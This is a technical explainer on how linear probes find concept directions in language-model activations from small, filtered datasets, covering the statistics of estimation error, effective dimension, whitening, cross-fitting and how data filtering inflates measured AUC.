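# Detecting a concept direction in model activations from small, filtered text datasets

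## What a concept direction is and how a probe looks for one

As a language model processes a text, it produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment at every stage of the computation. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work inside, try to work out what the numbers encode. In one of their most common methods, they collect some texts in which a concept is present and some in which it is absent, record the model's numbers on both groups, and look for a direction along which the groups differ. They call this a concept direction, and they call the simple classifier that searches for it a probe.

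Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study the layers of a neural network one at a time. The datasets can be very small. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an automated agent that builds each direction from 25 pairs of sentences, and the probes in *Don't Ask* (2026) use 20 to 24 questions per concept. Activations are lists of thousands of numbers, so it is not obvious how much a few dozen texts can reveal about them.

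Searching for a concept direction makes sense only if concepts correspond to directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that a model encodes a high-level property of a text as a direction in the space of its activations, and that the further a text's activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that this is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same, but most probing studies assume the simple version.

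Truth is the best-known example. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" through the LLaMA-2 models. They plotted the resulting vectors on the two axes of greatest variation, and in the larger models true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later showed one way such a pattern could arise. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false along a line, which helped it predict the next words.

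### Activations, layers and token positions

A model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation. Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers, so a twenty-token sentence yields 520 activations, or about 1.2 million numbers. A probe usually needs one activation per text, so the researcher has to choose which one to use.

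Many studies use the activations at the last token, because a model that works from left to right has by then processed the whole text. Others average the activations over all tokens (mean pooling). Marks and Tegmark chose a position by experiment. They ran the model on a false statement, swapped in activations from a true one at a single layer and position, and measured how much the model's true-or-false answer changed. Part of the effect came from activations at the punctuation mark that ends the statement, so they used that position, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they used the last word instead, the main axes sometimes separated statements by that word, so that all those ending in "China" formed one cluster, whether true or false.

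### The steps of a probing study

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) illustrate the whole procedure in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. They wanted to detect whether a sentence from a financial text concerns environmental, social or governance matters. An earlier team had collected 2,000 sentences for each topic from a corpus of 13.8 million, and three expert annotators had labelled them. Hazenoot and colleagues passed the sentences through four models, recorded the activations at nearly every layer, fitted a linear classifier to each layer and combined the results. Their best probe for environmental content correctly classified 95.1% of the sentences that were not used to fit it.

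Labels can also come from how the statements are written or from the model's own judgements. Marks and Tegmark paired each city with a right or a wrong country, so the label was known in advance. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) labels each argument by the model's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct, because the paper studies the model's judgement. These two kinds of label can lead to different directions, so a study should state which it used.

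Filtering is any rule that decides which collected texts stay in the dataset. In the financial dataset, keyword filters picked 500 of each topic's 2,000 sentences, though a keyword doesn't guarantee that a sentence is about the topic (one containing "green" may be about a traffic light). Marks and Tegmark kept only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries, and the first author deleted ambiguous words from the Spanish vocabulary by hand. Such filtering is sensible for studying clean cases, but it also raises the dataset's purity, the fraction of texts that carry any evidence about the label. A probe's score on clean texts may be a poor guide to its score on messier ones.

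The probe is then fitted and finally scored on held-out texts, which are texts not used for fitting. Choices such as which layer to use also need their own texts. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics. Ten topics were used to choose layers and the other fifteen for evaluation, so no topic was used for both.

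When texts are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead of a single split. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the texts into five parts, fit the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Every text then has a score from a probe fitted without it.

### Two ways to draw the line

The simplest probe uses the difference-in-means direction. Write $\mu_+$ for the mean activation of the texts with the concept and $\mu_-$ for the mean of those without it. The direction is

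$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

and a new text with activation $h$ gets the score $w \cdot h$. The probe places its threshold halfway between the two means' scores.

Logistic regression instead models the probability that a text has the concept as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that make the training labels most probable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression takes account of every training text, while difference-in-means depends only on the centres of the two classes.

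The two can differ greatly, even in two dimensions. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example for brain recordings that applies equally well to activations. The two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 1.02, the second has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30, so a text with an unusually low first coordinate tends to have a high second one.

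The difference in means is (3, 0), which points along the first axis, so the difference-in-means probe separates the classes with the vertical line $x_1 = 0$. The best possible linear classifier here uses the direction (1, 2) and the sloping line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 0$. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this same direction for bell-shaped classes of equal spread, given unlimited data. Difference-in-means misclassifies a positive-class text at (−0.2, 0.5) because it gives the text a negative score. Along (1, 2), the text scores −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8 and is classified correctly. Over many texts, the vertical line classifies about 93% correctly and the sloping line about 99%.

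The direction (1, 2) is better for sorting texts, but the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes and carries no information about the label by itself. The classifier gives it twice the weight of the first coordinate because it helps cancel noise in the first. Haufe and colleagues warn against using a classifier's weights to locate a concept, which here would mean looking mainly in the wrong coordinate. Marks and Tegmark make the same criticism of using logistic regression to find truth directions. They use the plain difference in means to identify the direction and correct for the covariance only when classifying more texts of the same kind.

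Good classification therefore does not determine a unique direction. Said and colleagues estimated directions from two separate halves of their evaluation topics and measured the cosine between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). For Yoruba messages in one small model, the average cosine was only 0.10, yet a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of messages correctly. In all 23 comparisons, difference-in-means directions agreed better across halves than logistic regression directions. This is some reason to prefer difference-in-means when there are few texts, although the study covers only one kind of sentiment and one setting of the logistic probe.

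### Scoring a probe, and a running example

Accuracy is the fraction of texts that the probe labels correctly, and guessing gives 50% when the two classes are the same size. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a good direction but a badly placed threshold can have a high AUC and low accuracy.

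Separation, written $s$, is the distance between the two class means in units of the standard deviation within a class, here measured along the probe's direction. In the toy dataset $s$ is 2.97 along the difference in means and 4.63 along (1, 2). If the scores in each class follow a bell curve of equal width, $s$ fixes the other two measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(s/2), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$$

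where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A separation of 1 gives an accuracy of 69% and an AUC of 0.76. A separation of 2 gives 84% and 0.92.

The running example from here on is a study of ordinary size. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B. It has 100 training texts and 100 test texts, and half the texts in each set contain the concept.

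Suppose the researchers decide beforehand to report a finding if the probe labels at least 59 of the 100 test texts correctly. A probe that labels texts at random will reach 59 about 4% of the time, and reporting a finding in those cases is a false positive. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. If the fitted probe's true accuracy is 60%, the power is about 62%, because the probe will reach 59 in that share of studies. If its true accuracy is 69%, the power is about 99%.

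The remaining 38% of studies in the weaker case end in a null result, meaning they do not distinguish the probe from chance (or from its baseline, if the study has one), even though the information is present in the activations. These figures assume independent texts and a single probe. Researchers who try every layer and report the best one need a stricter comparison, such as a permutation null, which repeats the whole analysis on shuffled labels.

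### Three meanings of "separable"

Papers often report that a model's activations "separate" two classes. The word can stand for three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the classes are separable in the training sample, meaning that some flat boundary puts every training text on its correct side. In the running example, this is almost uninformative, because with 100 texts in 4,096 dimensions such a boundary exists for practically any labelling, including random ones.

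Held-out accuracy and cross-validation test a stronger claim, that the two classes are separable on new texts of the same kind. This can be true for reasons that have little to do with the concept. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, a statement's truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to its text. A probe that tracked only the probability of the text could do well on held-out statements from that set, but it would fail on the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), where the correlation was −0.63.

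People usually want to know whether the classes are separable wherever the concept occurs. To test that, researchers have to fit the probe on one kind of text and score it on others. Marks and Tegmark did so, with mixed results. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the city statements and their negations separated along nearly perpendicular directions at layer 12, and these directions aligned only in later layers. But probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models, which plausible wording can't easily explain. Probes fitted to nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings did worse than chance on some of the true/false sets. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because all the statements were simple and uncontroversial.

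### Readable information and used information

Even a probe that passes the hardest of these tests shows only that the information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limit to the method's design, in which researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, and score it without reference to the model's own output. He cites experiments in which a probe recovered a property that was no use for the task the model had learned.

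In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a small model, 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two sets with a cross-validated AUC of 1.000. If the probe's direction helped determine whether the model answered, pushing activations towards the "invented" side should have made the model decline more often. But pushing them that way along the difference-in-means direction made it decline less often and fabricate more.

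Marks and Tegmark ran the same sort of intervention with more success. They added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured the shift in the model's true-or-false output, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treated them like true ones. For directions fitted to the city statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, difference-in-means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two kinds of probe had similar accuracy on the statements in question. This is evidence that the model uses something along the difference-in-means direction, but weaker evidence that the direction represents truth, because the difference-in-means direction from the nonfactual text scored 0.70.

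## What theory says about few examples in many dimensions

The probe in the running example has 4,096 weights and is trained on 100 labelled texts. A result that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 explains why it can always fit those texts perfectly. Its accuracy on new texts can be calculated from the strength of the concept and the number of dimensions that carry noise.

### Why a perfect training fit is always available

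Cover counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide a set of points. With $m$ points and two possible labels for each, there are $2^m$ labellings. Suppose the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. The number of labellings that a flat boundary can reproduce in $d$ dimensions is then

$$N(m,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{m-1}{k}$$

where $\binom{m-1}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ items from $m-1$. This is the version in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013), where the boundary need not pass through the origin. For three points in a plane the formula gives 8, which is every labelling. For four points it gives 14 of the 16. If the four are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are the ones that pair up opposite corners.

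*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's argument, which adds one point at a time. For any labelling of the old points that a boundary can produce, the new point can take at least one label. It can take either label if a boundary that produces the old labelling can also pass through the new point. Requiring the boundary to pass through that point removes one dimension, so this is true of $N(m,d-1)$ labellings. Therefore $N(m+1,d) = N(m,d) + N(m,d-1)$, and the sum above follows.

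In the running example, $m$ is 100 and $d$ is 4,096. The sum then covers every possible $k$ and comes to $2^{99}$, so $N = 2^{100}$, the total number of possible labellings. Simple algebra gives the same result. Requiring a score of exactly +1 or −1 on each text gives 100 equations in 4,097 unknowns (the weights and the threshold), which almost always have a solution. Perfect training accuracy therefore carries no information about the concept.

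This stays true for datasets much larger than most probing studies use. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) derives from Cover's theorem that the expected maximum number of randomly labelled points a linear boundary can separate is twice the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions and a free threshold, exactly half of all labellings are separable at 8,194 texts. That share falls from about 98% at 8,000 texts to about 1% at 8,400.

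Real activations may not be in general position, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable in that case. For example, no boundary can separate two copies of the same text with opposite labels. Activations might also lie in a flat region of far fewer dimensions, but even if 100 texts occupied only 50 dimensions, a boundary would still exist for 58% of labellings.

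### Expected accuracy on new texts

Suppose the activations of each class form a bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $D$ dimensions, and the centres of the two clouds are a distance $s$ apart. A researcher has $n$ training texts, half from each class, and computes the difference-in-means direction $w$ from them.

Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the class means, an arrow of length $s$. The average of $n/2$ texts has an error variance of $2/n$ in each dimension, so the difference between two such averages has an error variance of $4/n$. The estimate is $w = \Delta + e$, where $e$ is pure noise. The error in any one dimension is small, but there are $D$ of them, and together they give $e$ a squared length of about $4D/n$. A random arrow in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. By Pythagoras, then, $w$ has a squared length of about $s^2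 + 4D/n$, and its cosine with the true direction is

$$\cos(w,\Delta) \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 4D/n}}$$

Now score some new texts along $w$. The mean scores of the two classes differ by $w\cdot\Delta \approx s^2$, and the scores within a class have a standard deviation equal to the length of $w$. Dividing one by the other gives the separation along $w$, which is $s$ times the cosine. Since accuracy is $\Phi$ of half the separation,

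$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2}{2\sqrt{s^2 + 4D/n}}\right)$$

compared with $\Phi(s/2)$ for the true direction. (This ignores the error in the threshold, which at 100 texts is about a tenth of a standard deviation and costs very little.)

If a concept has $s = 2$ and all 4,096 dimensions are equally noisy, the true direction would classify texts with 84% accuracy. A direction estimated from 100 training texts has an expected accuracy of 56%, which rises to 67% with 1,000 texts and 80% with 10,000. The estimated direction's cosines with the true direction are 0.15, 0.44 and 0.84, respectively.

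So a study of the running example's size would probably miss this concept. At a true accuracy of 56%, the chance of labelling at least 59 of the 100 test texts correctly is only about one in three. (How far such a null result limits the strength of the concept depends on $D$ as well as on $n$.)

Weak concepts need disproportionately more texts. When the noise term $4D/n$ is much larger than $s^2$, the quantity inside $\Phi$ is roughly $s^2\sqrt{n}/(4\sqrt{D})$, so halving $s$ multiplies the number of texts needed for the same accuracy by about sixteen. To reach 60% accuracy in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, a probe needs about 17 texts when $s$ is 4, about 280 when $s$ is 2 and about 5,700 when $s$ is 1.

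The same calculation explains how a probe can beat chance with a direction that is mostly noise, as happened with the Yoruba messages of Said and colleagues. Two independent estimates share $\Delta$ but have separate errors, so the cosine between them should be about the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. The directions estimated from the two halves of their topics had a cosine of 0.10, which implies that each has a cosine of about 0.32 with the true direction. That is poor, but enough to beat chance.

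The derivation assumed independent texts, but many researchers write each text twice, once with the concept and once without ("He is a doctor", "She is a doctor"). These matched pairs give a more accurate direction because whatever the two versions share cancels when the researcher subtracts one class mean from the other. If the noise in the two halves of a pair has a correlation of 0.9, the error variance of $w$ falls to a tenth, so 100 paired texts give as good a direction as 1,000 independent ones. For the concept above, pairing raises the expected accuracy from 56% to 67%.

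Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, tested a more general version of this kind of formula, which allows the two classes to have different spreads. They trained simple class-mean probes on ResNet50, an image classifier, to tell pairs of new objects apart from one, two or five examples of each. The formula predicted the error rates well, both for ResNet50 and for recordings from monkey visual cortex. This is good evidence that the bell-curve assumption doesn't cause too much error, although it comes from vision and not from language models.

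Li and colleagues also report that high-dimensional classes are easier to learn from few examples. Their result differs from those above only because they hold a different quantity constant. They measure the distance between classes relative to the total spread of a class. If a fixed amount of spread is shared among more dimensions, each dimension gets less of it, and the errors in $w$ do less harm. The derivation above fixes the noise per dimension, so each extra dimension adds to the total noise.

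### Effective dimension

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. The accuracy formula still works if $D$ is an effective dimension, the number of equally noisy dimensions that would add as much error to the estimated direction as the real activations do.

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations within a class, with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ along its principal axes, and let $v$ be the variance along the concept direction. The error $e$ now has covariance $4\Sigma/n$. A noisy axis does harm twice, because it puts a large error into $w$ and new texts then vary widely along that same axis. The variance that $e$ adds to the scores of new texts is therefore a sum of squared variances, on average $4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n$. Measuring $s$ in units of $\sqrt{v}$ and dividing through gives the accuracy formula again, with

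$$D = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{v^2} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{v^2}$$

$D$ equals the number of dimensions when all the variances are equal. When they differ, $D$ is smaller than the number of dimensions if the variance along the concept direction is higher than the root-mean-square variance of the axes, and larger if it is lower.

$D$ can vary greatly with the direction of the concept. Suppose that ten of 4,096 dimensions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. If the concept lies along one of the ten high-variance dimensions, $D$ is about 10. If it lies along a low-variance dimension, $D$ is about 104,000, because noise from the ten high-variance dimensions dominates the estimate. With $s = 2$ and 100 texts, a difference-in-means probe would reach 83% accuracy in the first case and 51% in the second. The table gives expected accuracies for the same concept at other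 values of $D$.

| Effective dimension | 100 texts | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| 100 | 76% | 83% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 76% | 83% |
| 4,096 | 56% | 67% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 51% | 54% | 62% |

In *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model*, Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2021) prove an error bound for the difference-in-means probe. The bound contains the same expression, up to constant factors, and also covers noise that isn't exactly bell-shaped. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can do much better in the worst case if the researcher doesn't know the covariance. When the noise is equal in all directions, a more sophisticated classifier will not improve much on the 56%.

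### What measurements of language models suggest

Researchers rarely report $D$ itself. They more often report the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum of variances. It ranges from 1, when all variation lies along one line, to the number of dimensions in the activations. But it doesn't depend on where the concept lies, so in the toy example it is about 250 whether $D$ is 10 or 104,000.

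The participation ratio also comes out too low in small samples. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with $P$ texts and $Q$ recorded numbers per text, the measured value $\gamma_{\text{naive}}$ relates to the true value $\gamma$ roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

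With 100 texts and 4,096 dimensions, a true participation ratio of 500 would appear as about 82 and one of 50 as about 33, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than threefold. The bias arises because the usual calculation includes products of a text with itself. Chun and colleagues average only over products of different texts. Their correction is also useful for $D$, because the numerator of $D$ is $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which is also the denominator of the participation ratio.

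This bias makes some published spectra hard to interpret. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the variation in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions and a Qwen model with 2,048 drops to almost nothing after the first 50 to 140 dimensions, and concludes that most of the space is inert. But the paper used only 200 prompts, and 200 points can vary in at most 199 dimensions in any model. The drop comes before that limit, which is some evidence that the variation is concentrated, but 200 prompts are too few to show that thousands of dimensions are inert.

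*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and versions of GPT-2, because a few coordinates take huge values (up to about 8,000 in the Qwen model). Llama-3-8B, which has the same width as the running example, has no such extreme values, and its variance is spread over hundreds of components at every depth.

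A few coordinates with very large variance hurt a difference-in-means probe unless the concept happens to lie along them, even though they make the activations low-dimensional by most measures. If one coordinate has 90% of the within-class variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, $D$ for a concept in one of those other coordinates is over a billion. This argument assumes that the noise within a class has the same shape as the overall variation, which may not be true. Still, it is a strong reason to look at the variances before fitting anything.

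### When whitening and regularisation help

The usual remedy for unequal noise is whitening, which rescales the activations so that the noise is the same in every direction. A difference-in-means probe on whitened activations is called linear discriminant analysis. Whitening can increase the separation, as in the two-coordinate example from Haufe and colleagues, where it raises $s$ from 2.97 to 4.63.

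The drawback of whitening is that every dimension then counts equally, so $D$ becomes the full 4,096. In the toy example with ten loud dimensions, whitening with the true covariance raises accuracy from 51% to 56% when the concept is in a quiet dimension, but lowers it from 83% to 56% when the concept is in a loud one. Minsker and colleagues prove more generally that with at least as many dimensions as texts, linear discriminant analysis can do worse than plain averaging, even if the researcher knows the covariance exactly. The worst case is a concept along the noisiest direction. Linear discriminant analysis does better than averaging when there are far more texts than dimensions.

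For small samples, the accuracy formula depends mainly on $s^2/\sqrt{D}$. So, roughly, a whitening step that doubles $s$ improves accuracy if $D$ was above 256 before whitening and reduces it if $D$ was below 256.

In practice, the covariance has to be estimated. With two classes of 50 texts each, the within-class sample covariance has rank at most 98, so it has no inverse in 4,096 dimensions. Researchers therefore use shrinkage, which blends the sample covariance with a much simpler matrix, or add a penalty on large weights to an ordinary classifier. Minsker and colleagues point out that a very heavy penalty turns a least-squares probe back into plain averaging. With no penalty, the probe can fit every training text exactly.

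Minsker and colleagues find that an exact fit can beat a heavily penalised one when a few directions have much more noise than the rest and the concept lies mostly outside them. The exact fit has enough freedom to cancel the noise in those few directions, and it spreads the remaining error across the many low-noise ones. The result requires the low-noise directions to well outnumber the texts, and it fails if the concept is concentrated in the high-noise directions. Since researchers seldom know in advance which situation they are in, it makes sense to try several penalties and choose between them using texts excluded from the final score. Dropping or rescaling the few largest coordinates takes even less work. In the toy example, removing the ten high-noise dimensions reduces $D$ for a concept in the low-noise dimensions from 104,000 to 4,086.

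### Inflated separation and cross-fitting

The discussion so far treats $s$ as known, but researchers have to estimate it. The obvious estimate, the distance between the two training means, is far too large in small samples. This distance is the length of $w$, which is about $\sqrt{s^2 + 4D/n}$ when the noise is equal. In the running example, it is $\sqrt{4 \times 4{,}096/100} = 12.8$ standard deviations even with no concept at all, which looks like a very large effect. A real concept with $s = 2$ raises it only to 12.96.

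Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, demonstrate the problem on synthetic data with 768 dimensions, 300 texts and no true difference between the classes. The naive estimate of the separation was 3.24, close to the $\sqrt{4 \times 768/300} = 3.2$ that the formula predicts from noise alone.

Their remedy is cross-fitting, in which they estimate the difference on one half of the texts and check it on the other. They split the texts at random into halves $A$ and $B$, compute the difference between class means in each half, estimate a covariance with shrinkage from one half, and form

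$$\hat{s}^2 = \hat\Delta_A^\top\,\hat\Sigma_A^{-1}\,\hat\Delta_B$$

The naive estimate multiplies the error $e$ by itself, which always gives a positive number. Cross-fitting instead multiplies the error from one half of the data by the independent error from the other half, and that product is zero on average. The result is then averaged over four random splits. On the synthetic data with no difference, cross-fitting reduced the estimate from 3.24 to 0.50. In other tests with many dimensions per text, it reduced the estimate's typical error from 75% of the true separation to 8%.

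Cross-fitting removes the bias, but the estimate is still very noisy. In the running example with $s = 2$, the estimate of $s^2$ from a single split would average 4 with a standard deviation of about 5, even if the researcher knew the covariance. Some tests check only whether the class means differ, without estimating a direction, and these can succeed with fewer texts.

Cross-fitted values can be used to check whether it is realistic to assume 4,096 equally noisy dimensions. Hai and Li probed six language models with pairs of sentences that differed in an explicit word for gender, race, religion or age, and found separations of about 8 to 40. At $s = 8$, even the pessimistic formula gives 98% accuracy from 100 texts, so explicit words are easy to detect from very small datasets.

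Their weakest case, gender in freely paraphrased sentences, is more informative. The separation in Qwen2.5-7B was only 2.8. That model has 3,584 dimensions, and the dataset had at most 416 texts. With equal noise and independent texts, the AUC should have been about 0.80 at best, but Hai and Li measured 0.984. Matched pairs probably explain some of the gap, and the real $D$ may be far below 3,584. The estimate of $s$ may also be too low, since shrinkage tends to reduce it. The equal-noise figures therefore seem too pessimistic for matched pairs about explicit words. This may not hold for subtler concepts in unpaired texts, where much less of the noise may cancel.

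### The minimax rate and its limits

Statisticians often summarise how hard a learning problem is by its minimax rate, the worst-case error of the best possible method. For linear probes trained on $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the usual summary is that excess error, meaning the error above that of the ideal boundary, shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Hai and Li prove that for any learning method, and any $n$ above some multiple of $d$, there is a pair of bell-shaped classes on which the method's expected excess error is at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$.

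The worst case in the proof changes with the size of the dataset. It uses a concept with a separation of about $\tfrac12\sqrt{d/n}$, which gets weaker as texts are added. The proof therefore doesn't show that halving a probe's excess error always takes four times as many texts. For 5 dimensions and 100 texts, the separation is 0.11, and even the ideal boundary would be right only 52% of the time. The constant in the proof is also tiny, so the guaranteed excess error in this case is about a tenth of a percentage point.

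For a concept of fixed strength, the accuracy formula implies faster progress once $4D/n$ is small compared with $s^2$, with an excess error that shrinks like $D/n$. At $s = 2$ and $D = 4{,}096$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 texts cuts the excess error from 4.1 percentage points to 0.5, where the square-root rule would leave 1.3. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) supplies the geometric reason, which is that a small error in the angle of the boundary costs accuracy only in proportion to the square of that angle. *Optimal Discriminant Analysis in High-Dimensional Latent Factor Models* (2022) likewise finds that the minimax rate speeds up when the classes are far apart and slows down as the separation approaches zero. (Measured learning curves need not follow either rule.)

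The $d$ in the lower bound can also be smaller than 4,096. Hai and Li use the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a point can move while staying among its neighbours, and estimate it at 4 to 7 for their sentences. This differs from $D$. A long, winding curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its points can vary in hundreds of directions, and all of that variation makes a difference in means less precise. Hai and Li's sentences also came from templates, which limited how they could vary, and their method tended to underestimate the dimension, by up to 40% in tests with 25 true dimensions.

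Hai and Li also prove an upper bound on how far a probe's error on new texts can exceed its training error. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it is loose when there are few texts. One of its terms is $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of training texts and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For 100 texts and 95% confidence, that term alone is 0.41, so the bound can't guarantee an accuracy above 59%, even for a probe with no training errors. Scoring a finished probe on 100 held-out texts gives a much tighter guarantee, because a standard inequality then puts the true accuracy at no more than about 12 percentage points below the measured one, with the same confidence.

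## How filtering changes the apparent signal

Two researchers can probe the same model with the same method and report very different held-out scores because one of them discarded more texts. A filter changes the population that the study measures. The 100 test texts in the running example might represent all customer complaints, or only those that contain the word "furious". Some filters just make a real signal easier to detect, but others create a signal unrelated to the concept, and a few remove a real signal.

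### Removing uninformative texts

Suppose each sentence is labeled with the gender of the person it describes, but only 30% of the sentences contain a word that reveals it, such as "he" or "mother". The purity of this dataset, $\alpha$, is 0.3. The other sentences also have labels, but their wording doesn't reveal the person's gender.

Hai and Li derive the highest AUC that a linear probe can reach on a mixture of informative and uninformative texts. Along the best direction, scores have a standard deviation of 1 and centre on $+s/2$ for informative texts in one class, $-s/2$ for informative texts in the other, and 0 for uninformative texts in either class. The AUC is the probability that a random text from the first class scores higher than a random text from the second.

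- With probability $\alpha^2$, both texts are informative. Their means differ by $s$, so the positive text scores higher with probability $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$.
- With probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, only one is informative. The means differ by $s/2$, and the probability is $\Phi(s/(2\sqrt{2}))$.
- With probability $(1-\alpha)^2$, neither is informative, and the comparison is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives

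$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

If the informative texts are perfectly separable, this simplifies to $1-(1-\alpha)^2/2$, which is 0.755 at a purity of 0.3. An AUC of 0.755 could therefore come from either a perfectly separable signal in 30% of the texts or a weak one ($s \approx 1$) in all of them. Hai and Li also prove that no nonlinear classifier can achieve a higher AUC than the formula gives, provided the uninformative texts are centred exactly halfway between the classes.

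A perfect filter would keep the informative texts and discard the rest without using the labels. In the running example, it would leave 30 of the 100 test texts. The AUC would rise but also become noisier, because an uninformative probe's AUC has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$ on $n$ test texts. For small $s$, the formula gives an AUC about $\alpha s/(2\sqrt\pi)$ above 0.5. The filter multiplies this excess by $1/\alpha$ and the noise by $1/\sqrt\alpha$, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of $1/\sqrt\alpha$, or about 1.8 at a purity of 0.3.

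The table gives exact values for a probe that already has the best direction. The last two columns show how far the expected AUC is above 0.5, measured in standard deviations of the AUC under chance.

| Separation $s$ | AUC, all 100 texts | AUC, 30 informative texts | Distance above chance, all 100 | Distance above chance, 30 informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
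| 4 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

At $s = 8$, filtering raises the AUC substantially but improves the signal-to-noise ratio by only 7%. The unfiltered probe already ranks almost every pair that includes an informative text correctly, so filtering mostly removes pairs that the probe ranks at chance. For perfectly separable texts with a purity above 0.38, filtering would slightly lower the signal-to-noise ratio.

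Filtering the training texts also helps, because uninformative texts shrink the difference between the two class means from $\Delta$ to $\alpha\Delta$. By the same reasoning as before, a perfect filter makes a weak signal $1/\sqrt\alpha$ times clearer relative to the noise in the estimated direction. Filtering both the training and test texts gives a total gain of about $1/\alpha$, which is 3.3 at a purity of $\alpha = 0.3$.

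If an imperfect filter keeps a fraction $q$ of all texts and a fraction $k$ of the informative ones, the gain for a weak signal is $k/\sqrt q$, compared with $1/\sqrt\alpha$ for a perfect filter. A keyword search that keeps a quarter of the texts must therefore keep more than half of the informative ones to improve the signal. Keyword searches can miss informative texts that contain none of the keywords. For example, Hai and Li's probe for explicit gender words could partly distinguish stereotypically male occupations from female ones in sentences with no such words.

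The formula above applies when both classes are informative. If the classes are "concept present" and "concept absent", an uninformative positive text looks just like a negative one. The limit is then $\alpha\,\Phi(s/\sqrt2) + (1-\alpha)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of positive texts that really contain the concept. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the limit can't exceed 0.65. Fixing this requires better labels, because a label-blind filter that removed the uninformative positives would remove the negatives too.

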